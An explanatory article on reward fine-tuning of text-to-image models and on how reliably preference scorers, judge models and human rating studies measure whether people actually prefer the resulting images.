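# Reward-based fine-tuning of generative models: do measured preference gains match human judgement?

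## How is a generative model fine-tuned on a reward?

Reward fine-tuning further trains an already trained generative model to raise its reward, a numerical score that an automatic procedure gives to the model's outputs. Developers use it on models that generate images, video, music and text, though most of the research concerns text-to-image models. The reward usually comes from a preference scorer, a second neural network trained on human choices between outputs to score new ones. Common scorers for images include PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Developers often present a rise in the score as a gain in human preference, but whether people actually prefer the new images depends partly on how the training works.

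### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models. Both learn from real images mixed with random noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two widely used image models, mix them along a straight line: xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where x₀ is a real image, x₁ is pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network receives xₜ, t and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the image to the noise (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Flow-GRPO*). To generate a picture, the sampler draws fresh noise and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until t reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default. Older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, but after a rescaling, both kinds compute the next state by adding the network's output times a step size to the current state (Xue, Wu and colleagues,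 2025, *DanceGRPO*).

This first training fits the model to the distribution of its training images, but users mostly want something else, such as high perceived image quality (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*). *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists failures that include wrong numbers of objects, duplicated or distorted limbs, and styles that most people do not like, and attributes them to noisy training data that differ from the prompts people write. One remedy is to generate many images for each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, but this takes dozens of attempts for every finished image. Reward fine-tuning does the extra computation during training instead, so that a single attempt scores well.

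### The objective and the KL penalty

Most methods aim at some version of the following objective, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *MARBLE*, a method for training on several rewards at once:

maximize E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

Here c is a prompt, x is an image the model generates for it, and r(x, c) is the reward. E is the average over prompts and the images the model currently generates, so it shifts as the model changes. The model in training is p, and q is the base model, a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(x|c) / q(x|c)] over images drawn from p. It is zero when the two models generate images with the same probabilities and grows as p concentrates on images that q would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

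In theory, the best p multiplies the base model's probability for each image by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose two images are equally likely under the base model and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the ideal fine-tuned model generates the higher-scoring image about 2.7 times as often. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. A small β therefore makes the model strongly favour an image that scores only modestly higher, whether or not a person would see any difference between the two.

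Computing p(x|c) for an image generated in dozens of steps takes a lot of compute, so implementations apply the penalty at each step instead. Liu and colleagues use a sampler that draws each step from a Gaussian with the same variance in both models. The divergence at each step is then the squared distance between the two networks' predicted velocities, multiplied by a known factor.

The penalty matters even when it barely changes the score. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, the model averaged 23.41 on test prompts without the penalty and 23.31 with it. But without the penalty, the outputs converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect this loss of variety. Stopping the unpenalized run early was not a substitute for the penalty. The penalized runs matched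 the high reward and kept the image quality, though they needed longer training. Black and colleagues, however, use only the reward in their objective, and Xue and colleagues omit the penalty by default because they saw little difference in performance.

### Passing the scorer's gradient back

A preference scorer is itself a neural network, so one can calculate how each small change to an image would change its score. The most direct training route sends that information back into the generator. In Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), the algorithm that Xu and colleagues introduced along with their scorer, one update runs as follows:

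1. Draw a prompt and a fresh sample of noise.
2. Run the sampler without recording gradients until a random late step, between the 30th and the 40th of 40.
3. Take one step with gradients on, and jump from there straight to a prediction of the finished image.
4. Score the predicted image, convert the score into a loss, and pass the gradient back through the scorer and the one recorded step to the generator's weights.

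Xu and colleagues chose late steps after predicting the finished image from different points of the process and scoring each prediction. All the scores were low up to step 15, and good and bad generations separated clearly only from about step 30. Always using the last step made training unstable. ReFL also trains on ordinary text-image pairs with the original loss, which keeps the model near its starting point without an explicit KL term.

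DRaFT, a method by Kevin Clark and colleagues from the same year, passes the gradient back through the whole sampling chain, or through only its last few steps to save memory. Both methods need a scorer with a usable gradient, which excludes rules that count objects with a detector or compare the text in an image with the text in the prompt. Xue and colleagues add that memory use becomes a serious problem for video.

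### Reinforcement learning from sampled images

The second route treats the scorer as a black box. The model generates images, the scorer gives each one a number, and training makes the steps that led to high numbers more likely. Black and colleagues developed this approach for diffusion models and called it denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). They describe generation as a series of decisions in which the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only after the last step. The probability of the whole image is intractable, but each step is a Gaussian draw whose probability can be computed exactly. The update therefore sums the gradients of the log-probabilities of all the steps and multiplies the result by the final reward. Because no gradient has to pass back through the reward, almost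 any number can serve as one, and Black and colleagues tested several, including the size of the image file after JPEG compression.

Flow-matching models posed an obstacle, because their usual sampler is deterministic. The same starting noise always gives the same picture, so there are no alternative steps to compare. Liu and colleagues added random noise to every step and corrected the direction of movement to compensate, so that the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same in theory. They then applied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the training of language models. For each prompt their method, Flow-GRPO, generates a group of 24 images and gives each one an advantage:

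advantage = (image's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The advantage replaces the raw reward in the update, so each image is compared only with others for the same prompt. An easy prompt, on which every image scores well, therefore gives the model no extra credit. To save time, Flow-GRPO generates its training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 used after training. The 10-step images have drifting colours and blurred detail, but their ranking within the group still provides a training signal, and training ran more than four times as fast.

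In a made-up example of one update, PickScore is the reward and the group for one prompt has four images instead of 24. The mean score is 22.2 and the standard deviation is 0.316.

| Image | Score | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.8 | −0.4 | −1.26 |
| B | 22.0 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| C | 22.4 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
| D | 22.6 | +0.4 | +1.26 |

Each image took 10 steps, so the group supplies 40 steps, and each step receives its image's advantage. For each step, the algorithm divides the step's probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated the image. Before the weights first change, the two sets are identical, so this ratio is 1. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that the method then reduces to a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty. The update moves the network's predictions towards the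 steps that produced D and, half as strongly, C, and away from the steps that produced A and B.

If the algorithm reuses the same images for further updates, the ratios move away from 1, and a clipping rule limits their effect on the objective. With a clipping range of 0.1, raising the ratio for a step of image D above 1.1 adds nothing more to the objective, and neither does lowering the ratio for a step of image A below 0.9. The algorithm subtracts β times the KL term from the total.

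Because of the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would have been exactly the same if the four scores had been 22.18, 22.19, 22.21 and 22.22. A spread of 0.04 points therefore affects the update as strongly as a spread of 0.8, although the smaller spread may be nothing but error in the scorer.

DanceGRPO applies the same group-relative update to diffusion and flow models, for both images and video. Xue and colleagues start all images in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noise led to reward hacking in their video runs. They train on a random 60% of the steps. When they use several scorers, they add the advantages rather than the scores, so that a scorer that gives large numbers doesn't dominate the others. Such work has multiplied since mid-2025 and now extends to speech and 3D generation, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*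 (2026).

### Learning from preferred and rejected pairs

The third route drops the separate scorer and trains directly on human choices. It rests on a formula that also underlies the scorers themselves, the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The model assigns each item a hidden strength. If items i and j have strengths s(i) and s(j), the probability that a person chooses i is, in the form that *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives:

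P(i over j) = exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(i)) + exp(s(j))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))

ImageReward gives each image a score, and the modelled probability that a person prefers one image to another depends only on the difference between their scores, with equal scores giving 50%. Xu and colleagues trained the network on pairs of images that people had ranked, adjusting it to make those rankings as probable as possible.

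Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on human choices without a separate scorer. The ideal model p of the KL objective multiplies the probabilities of the base model q by exp(r/β), so the reward of an image equals β·log[p(x|c) / q(x|c)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels in a comparison of two images for the same prompt, so DPO can use the generator's own probabilities in place of the strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula.

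Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted this to images as Diffusion-DPO. Because the probability of a finished image is impractical to compute, they use the denoising error instead. Each update adds noise to a preferred and a rejected image for the same prompt, then measures how well the current model and the base model each predict that noise. The loss falls when the current model's improvement over the base model is larger for the preferred image than for the rejected one. It can also fall when the model only gets worse at predicting the noise in the rejected image. β again controls how far the model can move from the base model.

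DPO's preference pairs do not always come from people. When Liu and colleagues compared DPO with their own method, Flow-GRPO, they used a scorer to form the pairs, treating the highest-scoring image in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. DPO did better when the model generating the images was renewed every 40 updates than when it stayed fixed, but Flow-GRPO beat both versions. DPO trained on such pairs inherits the scorer's errors, as the first two routes do.

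### What a gap in scores predicts

The Bradley–Terry formula can also convert a reported gap in scores into a predicted win rate, provided the scores are on the right scale. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes PickScore, which represents the prompt and the image as two vectors and multiplies their inner product by a learned factor. Training compares two images through the exponentials of these scaled scores, as in the formula above, so a difference between two PickScores converts directly. The code in Hugging Face's *Model Card for PickScore v1* also applies the scaling before it turns the scores into probabilities.

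In Zhao and colleagues' results, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had an average PickScore of 22.34. A Flow-GRPO version trained to place the right objects in the picture scored 22.51, and one trained on PickScore itself scored 23.50. The first gap is 0.17, which gives a predicted win rate over the base model of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.17)), or about 54%. The second is 1.16, which gives about 76%. If PickScore predicts human preferences accurately, a rise of less than 1% in the average score means people prefer the fine-tuned model's images slightly more than half the time, and a rise of about 5% means they prefer them about three times in four.

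The conversion can go wrong because some papers report PickScore before scaling. Xue and colleagues report 0.224 for FLUX, while Zhao and colleagues report 22.84, so the gaps in Xue and colleagues' paper look about a hundred times smaller. Ties also complicate the conversion. Kirstain and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each image, so 54% is the share of wins plus half the share of ties.

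Using the average gap can also give the wrong win rate, because the formula is curved. Suppose the fine-tuned model gains 3.16 points on half the prompts and loses 0.84 on the other half. The average gap is still 1.16, for which the formula predicts a 76% win rate. But the predicted win rates for the two halves are about 96% and 30%, which average 63%.

Percentage gains are even harder to interpret. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave each prediction unchanged but shrink the percentage gain. Xue and colleagues' largest headline figure is a 181% improvement in a motion-quality score for video, which rose from 1.37 to 3.85. With 10 added to both scores, the same improvement would be 22%.

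### Three kinds of reported gain

A paper on reward fine-tuning can use three different measures to report an improvement in preference. The first is the score from the scorer used in training. A rise in this score shows that the optimization worked, but the score can rise even if the images get worse in ways the scorer misses. The second is the score from a held-out scorer, which was not used in training. This is stronger evidence, but only to the extent that the two scorers make different errors. The third is the human win rate, the share of comparisons in which people choose the fine-tuned model's image over one from the base model or a competitor. Only the win rate measures human preference directly, though it depends on who judges, which prompts they see and what question they answer.

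*MARBLE* reports all three kinds of result, with ratings instead of a win rate, and the results do not agree. Zhao and colleagues trained on five rewards, including PickScore and HPSv2. They describe four other metrics as held out, but only three are, because the fourth, HPSv2.1, is a later version of a scorer they trained on. Their model averaged 22.83 on PickScore, against 23.80 for a competitor that another group had trained on its rewards in stages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would be expected to choose the competitor's image about 73% of the time.

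Zhao and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate 30 images from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model made each image. Their own model received 4.41 for image quality and the competitor 3.58. The study is small, and they claim no statistical significance for it, but the raters ranked the two models in the opposite order to PickScore.

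## How well do preference scorers predict what people choose?

One study with 20 raters is not enough to show whether PickScore predicts human preferences in general. Researchers test scorers on far larger sets of human choices and report two measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of image pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the image a person chose. System-level correlation is how closely the scorer's ranking of generative models matches people's ranking. A scorer can have mediocre pairwise accuracy and still rank models almost perfectly. Both measures also depend on which people's choices the scorer was trained and tested on.

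### Whose choices the scorers learned from

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 date from 2023. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, describe HPSv2, and Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, describe its successor. The four scorers differ in almost every ingredient:

| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Annotators from a labelling company | 4,375 users of a web app | 57 contractors | Vetted annotators, 9 to 19 per pair, plus Midjourney users |
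| Images | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants | Four models and real photographs | 16 models and real photographs |
| Prompts | DiffusionDB | The users' own | DiffusionDB after rewriting by ChatGPT, photo captions | HPSv2's prompts, new photo captions, Midjourney users' prompts |
| Human choices | 137,000 | 584,000 | 798,000 | 1.17 million |
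| Backbone | BLIP | CLIP | CLIP | Qwen2-VL-7B |

DiffusionDB is a public collection of prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion and the resulting images. The backbone is the pretrained network that each team adapted. CLIP and BLIP relate images to captions. Qwen2-VL is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) and is much larger than either.

PickScore's data come from people who judged images generated from their own prompts. In an app built by Kirstain and colleagues, a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. ImageReward's annotators instead judged images generated from other people's prompts. Xu and colleagues had them rate each image for prompt alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank four to nine images per prompt. The annotators also had written guidance for when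 these criteria conflicted.

Wu and colleagues also paid people to rank images, but first used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts and reduce each to one plain sentence. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, 28.5% mention the website ArtStation, and many combine contradictory styles. They also criticize open collection on the web, noting that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's dataset, use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues had tried to reduce the effect of this repetition by giving examples with frequent prompts less weight in training.

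For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators who matched professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. They trained the network only on pairs that these annotators judged with an agreement level above 95%. The network predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, so doubtful labels do less harm than if it predicted a single number.

### Accuracy on single pairs

Ma and colleagues compared the scorers on test sets from all four datasets. HPSv2 was trained on HPDv2, and HPSv3 on HPDv3. The last row shows how often people matched other people's choices, as reported in the papers that introduced the datasets. All figures are percentages.

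| | ImageReward's test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| People | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

ImageReward predicts people's choices on 65% of the pairs in its own test set, where guessing would get 50%. Two of its annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers on 71.2%. HPSv3 uses a far larger network and was trained on about nine times as many human choices, but it scores less than two points higher on the same test set. Much of the remaining error is probably disagreement among people, which no scorer can remove.

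Accuracy on HPDv2 is higher partly because the pairs are easier. ImageReward's test images all come from Stable Diffusion, whereas each HPDv2 pair compares images from two different models, some of which are much better than others. Wu and colleagues report that agreement between annotators was 93.1% when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, an older and weaker model, but 62.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, which are similarly good. HPSv2's score of 83.3% also slightly overstates its accuracy, because Wu and colleagues tuned its training settings for accuracy on the same test set.

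Pairs that are hard to judge matter most for reward fine-tuning. Flow-GRPO compares images made by one model for the same prompt, so its comparisons resemble those in ImageReward's test set more than those in HPDv2. If annotators agree on only about two thirds of such pairs, much of the ranking within each training group does not reflect a shared human preference.

On the test set of HPDv3, which includes newer generators such as FLUX, the three scorers from 2023 reach only 59% to 66%, against 77% for HPSv3 and 86.7% for its 2026 extension, *HPSv3++*. The 2023 scorers are therefore out of date as models of preference, although papers from 2025 and 2026 still use them as rewards and as metrics. New data alone do not explain HPSv3's improvement, because when Ma and colleagues replaced Qwen2-VL with CLIP and trained it on the same data, it reached 63.5%, slightly below the old PickScore. A smaller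 Qwen2-VL with two billion parameters reached 66.3%, so the large backbone seems to have been necessary for learning from the new choices.

### Why the annotators did worse than PickScore

On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore scored 70.5% and human annotators 68.0%, which Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman performance. Both figures should be compared with the 56.8% that random guessing scores, not with 50%, because the test allows ties. A prediction gets one point if it matches the user's label, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. Someone who always answered "tie" would get half a point on every pair with a winner and a full point on every tie, and would score 56.8% if about 14% of the pairs were ties.

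The annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 11 points above chance, and PickScore scored 14 points above. The test had only 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of roughly two points, and PickScore's lead is suggestive at best.

Kirstain and colleagues attribute PickScore's lead over the annotators to the annotators not knowing what the app's users had in mind. Users often left part of their idea out of the prompt, then chose the image that came closer to that idea. The annotators saw only the prompt and the two images. PickScore had no access to the idea either, but it was trained on more than half a million choices by users of the same app, so it could learn what such users tend to like.

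A second reason is statistical. Suppose 70% of people prefer image A to image B. Two people drawn at random both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A scorer can beat that rate without any special insight. If it always picks A, the majority choice, it agrees with a random person 70% of the time, which is the most any scorer could achieve on such pairs.

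The other datasets fit this pattern. ImageReward matched individual annotators on 65.3% of pairs and the majority of annotators on 70.5%, though the second figure varied widely. On HPDv2, two people agreed on 78.1% of pairs, while one person agreed with the average ranking on 85.0%. HPSv2's 83.3% lies between the two. "Superhuman" here means only that the scorer predicts a stranger's choice better than another stranger does, not that it judges an image better than the person who wanted it.

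### How a scorer can misjudge pairs and still rank models correctly

Suppose models A and B each make one image for each of 1,000 prompts, and people choose A's image for 600 of them. Scorer 1 matches people's choice on 65% of the pairs, whether they chose A's image or B's. Scorer 2 also matches 65% overall, but some feature of B's images raises its scores, so it matches only 55% of the choices for A and 80% of the choices for B.

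| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A where people chose A (600 prompts) | 390 | 330 |
| Picks A where people chose B (400 prompts) | 140 | 80 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Win rate of A according to the scorer | 53% | 41% |

Scorer 1 gets 350 pairs wrong and still puts A ahead, because its errors favour neither model and mostly cancel out. Given enough prompts, such errors don't change the ranking, however many models are compared. With 1,000 prompts, Scorer 1 would put A ahead about 97% of the time, and with 100 prompts about 70% of the time.

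Its errors do shrink the gap. If a is the pairwise accuracy and w the human win rate, the scorer's win rate is

a·w + (1 − a)·(1 − w) = ½ + (2a − 1)·(w − ½)

At an accuracy of 65%, 2a − 1 is 0.3, so a human lead of ten points over an even split becomes three.

Scorer 2 has the same accuracy but ranks the models incorrectly. Using more prompts would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Pairwise accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a scorer will rank two models correctly, which also depends on whether its errors favour one of them.

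### Rankings in practice

On ordinary models, the scorers' errors seem to cancel out fairly well. Ma and colleagues compared the scorers' rankings with the human ranking on a benchmark of 11 models, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. HPSv2 had a correlation of 0.87, even though it picks the right image in only 65.3% of HPDv3's pairs. HPSv3 had 0.94, PickScore 0.81, ImageReward 0.77 and plain CLIP 0.30. But HPSv2 was weak on close rivals, giving identical scores to FLUX.1-dev, Playground v2.5 and Infinity.

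Scorers trained on preferences usually predict people's choices better than the metrics they replaced. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompts. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to its prompt. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested preference scorers and these older metrics on the PartiPrompts Arena, a website where visitors had voted on images from four models. The reported correlation with human votes was 0.83 for the preference scorer HPSv2, 0.81 for ImageReward, another preference scorer, 0.70 for FID and 0.12 for CLIPScore.

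These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. HPSv2, ImageReward and FID all ranked the four models in the same order as people did, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.70 reflects only how the scores are spaced. The published values are also squared correlations, so they don't show whether a correlation is positive or negative. MPS, another scorer trained on human choices, has a value of 0.65 in the same table, but it ranked people's favourite, Stable Diffusion XL, last. Its correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.81.

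The results are weaker for newer models. The supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* compares automatic metrics with a public leaderboard's human ranking of nine such models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The squared correlation was 0.69 for ImageReward, 0.48 for HPSv2, 0.08 for FID and zero for CLIPScore. ImageReward and HPSv2 each ordered 29 of the 36 pairs of models the same way as the human ranking. HPSv2 ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo seventh, while visitors to the leaderboard ranked it second.

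Kirstain and colleagues found that a metric can even reverse the human ranking. They ran three models at three guidance scales each, where the guidance scale controls how strongly generation follows the prompt. Across the nine combinations, human win rates correlated at 0.917 with win rates from PickScore and at −0.900 with those from FID. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that a high guidance scale makes images more vivid, which people like, but less similar to the photographs FID compares them with.

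FID thus agreed with human votes when the models differed in overall ability, and went against them when much of the difference came from one setting that changes how the images look. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model may be more like the second case, because the two share most of their abilities. If so, how well a scorer ranks unrelated models is a poor guide to how well it will compare a fine-tuned model with its base.

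### Twelve metrics on eight kinds of prompt

Overall preference depends on both how good an image looks and how well it matches the prompt, and scorers differ in how well they capture the match. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared 12 metrics with human scores for 2,400 images. The prompts fell into eight categories, and the human scores measured whether the image showed the right objects, attributes and relations. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the human scores for the best metric in each category and for three common metrics.

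| Category | Best metric | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score, 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Shape | ImageReward, 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Texture | ImageReward, 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Position in two dimensions | VQAScore, 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Position in three dimensions | DSG, 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Other relations | HPS, 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
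| Number of objects | TIFA, 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore, 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

No metric did best in every category. DA Score, VQAScore, DSG and TIFA turn the prompt into questions, such as whether the ball is red, and have a vision-language model answer them from the image. These question-based metrics did best in five categories, and scorers trained on preferences, such as HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2), did best in three. However, many question-based scores were close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell a good image from a slightly better one.

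PickScore did worse than ImageReward in every category and worse than CLIPScore in seven of the eight, even though it beats both at predicting choices on Pick-a-Pic. This is probably because PickScore was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, who chose whichever image they liked, while ImageReward's annotators had to rate prompt alignment before ranking images. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scores a more attractive image above one that matches the prompt better. A rise in PickScore is therefore weak evidence that a model follows prompts better.

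All 2,400 images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods of the same period, so the exact order of the metrics may not hold for current generators. The difficulty of the images also matters. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) objected that developers had validated alignment metrics on images that were easy to tell apart. The researchers built sets of images with more and more errors for the same prompt. TIFA, DSG and similar metrics did not order these significantly better than CLIPScore, especially when the errors were ones that generators make naturally.

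### Judge models

Many recent benchmarks use a judge model, a general vision-language model prompted to grade or compare images. How well judge models agree with people depends heavily on the task.

The simplest task is checking whether an image meets one stated requirement of its prompt. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had five people do this for 1,200 image-requirement pairs from ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority on 86% of the pairs, the newer GPT-5.6 on 87%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 76%. Individual annotators agreed with the majority of the other four about 95% of the time.

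The percentages make the judges look better than they are, because most requirements were met. The scores Wang and colleagues list for the ten models imply that people accepted 992 of the 1,200 cases, so a judge that passed every case would have agreed with people 83% of the time. Of the 208 requirements that people considered unmet, Gemini wrongly passed 73 and Qwen 128. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.53 for Gemini and only 0.21 for Qwen.

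Yet the ranking of the ten models correlated with the human ranking at 0.96 under Gemini and 0.90 under Qwen. Scorer 1 showed the same pattern. The ten models were also far apart, with people judging that they met between 61% and 94% of the requirements. The order was less reliable where models were close. People ranked FLUX.2-dev fourth and Gemini ranked it sixth, in a part of the table where neighbouring models differ by one to three points.

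Judging which of two images is better is harder, and how the question is asked makes a large difference. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared having a judge score each image separately with having it see both images and pick one. On the text-to-image pairs of GenAI-Bench, a set of human preferences, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people 49.1% of the time with separate scores and 60.5% with direct comparison. Direct comparison also made its answers more stable over repeated runs.

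Li and colleagues ranked image-editing models from direct comparisons, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes. Ranking the models by separate scores gave a correlation of 0.36. Most of those scores came from other papers, so varying test conditions may explain some of the difference. The result also may not carry over to images made from text alone.

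*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of judge models. It contains 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation and image editing, with outputs from 23 recent models and agents. Hu and colleagues kept only pairs on which human experts strongly agreed, and people reach more than 90% accuracy on them. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge tested, reached 75% to 80% depending on the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 66% to 75%, Qwen3-VL-32B about 64%, and GPT-4o, which many papers had used as a judge, 59%. A later study, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), found nearly the same averages for GPT-4o (59.7%) and for a judge with 32 billion parameters (64.6%).

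An accuracy of 64% is much worse on this benchmark than ImageReward's 65% is on its own test set, because people agree almost completely on this benchmark's pairs. ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other no more often than the scorer agreed with them. Accuracy on different benchmarks is therefore comparable only after accounting for how often people agree on each.

### Images from training against the scorer

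None of these tests used images from a model trained to raise the score being tested. The closest experiment, by Kirstain and colleagues, used the score to select images instead of to train a model. They generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and kept the one with the highest PickScore for each prompt. Annotators preferred it to an ordinary image from the same model in 71.4% of comparisons. PickScore was therefore still useful for selecting one image out of 100, but all of those images came from an unmodified model.

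Reward fine-tuning changes the model itself, so images that score highly by mistake also become more common. A scorer whose errors favoured no model before training can then favour the fine-tuned one, as Scorer 2 favoured B, and its accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal this. HPSv3's 77% accuracy on HPDv3, for example, was measured on images made before anyone optimized for its score. Scores can also become less informative during training. In one run in *HPSv3++*, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, partly because the images had become more alike.

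## How reliable are the human ratings used as the standard?

Researchers test preference scorers and fine-tuned models against human studies, in which people rate outputs or choose between them. Papers often omit details of these studies that affect the result. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers and found a human study in only 20. Of those 20, four reported how many ratings each image received, 17 omitted where the raters came from, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

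### The question and the raters

Researchers can ask raters which image they prefer overall, which looks better, or which matches the prompt, and the same models can rank differently depending on the question. Otani and colleagues had crowd workers score images from four models, on scales of 1 to 5, for fidelity (how much the image looks like a real photograph) and prompt alignment.

| | Fidelity | Prompt alignment |
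|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 4.35 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 |

Stable Diffusion ranked first on both scales, but the order of the other three models was reversed from one scale to the other. A paper that used only one scale could accurately report GLIDE as either the second-best model or the worst. When raters are asked for an overall preference, each rater decides how much weight to give each quality.

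The wording of rating labels also affects how much raters agree. In a pilot with 200 images, Otani and colleagues compared general labels with more specific ones, which described, for example, whether the image looked AI-generated or real. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The specific labels raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment.

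Raters also differ in their knowledge and motives. The person who wrote a prompt knows what the image was for, while a stranger, such as an outside annotator in the Pick-a-Pic test, knows only what the prompt says. Colleagues of the researchers may take more care than strangers, but they may also recognize the new model's style. Crowd workers paid per task earn more by working faster.

Otani and colleagues measured the effect of hurrying on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers who had passed only checks of their age and approval record took a median of 12 seconds per task. Their alpha for fidelity was 0.11, and they rated generated images 0.97 points below real photographs. "Masters", workers whom the platform singles out for good performance, took 25 seconds, reached an alpha of 0.53 and rated generated images 1.93 points below real photographs. The less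 careful group found only about half the difference. Random answers also pull a win rate toward 50%. If a fifth of the raters choose at random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 58%.

### Prompts, seeds, ties and blinding

Researchers can favour their own model without altering any votes if they choose prompts after seeing the images or show the best of several attempts. Fixing the prompts and the random seed (the number that determines the starting noise) in advance prevents this. A single seed gives only one image per prompt, so the study needs many prompts to average out luck.

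Raters agree less on hard prompts. In the main study by Otani and colleagues, alpha for alignment was 0.48 on captions of everyday photographs but 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with long texts, rare words and misspellings.

The reported result depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose people prefer the fine-tuned model in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the base model in 30 and call 30 a tie. The win rate is 57% if the researchers drop the ties and 55% if they count each as half a win. The "win or tie" rate is 70%. All three figures are correct, but only the first two can be compared with an even split of 50%.

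Taking the majority vote of several raters can also raise the measured win rate. If each image from the fine-tuned model would win 60% of individual votes, it would win about 65% of majority votes among three people.

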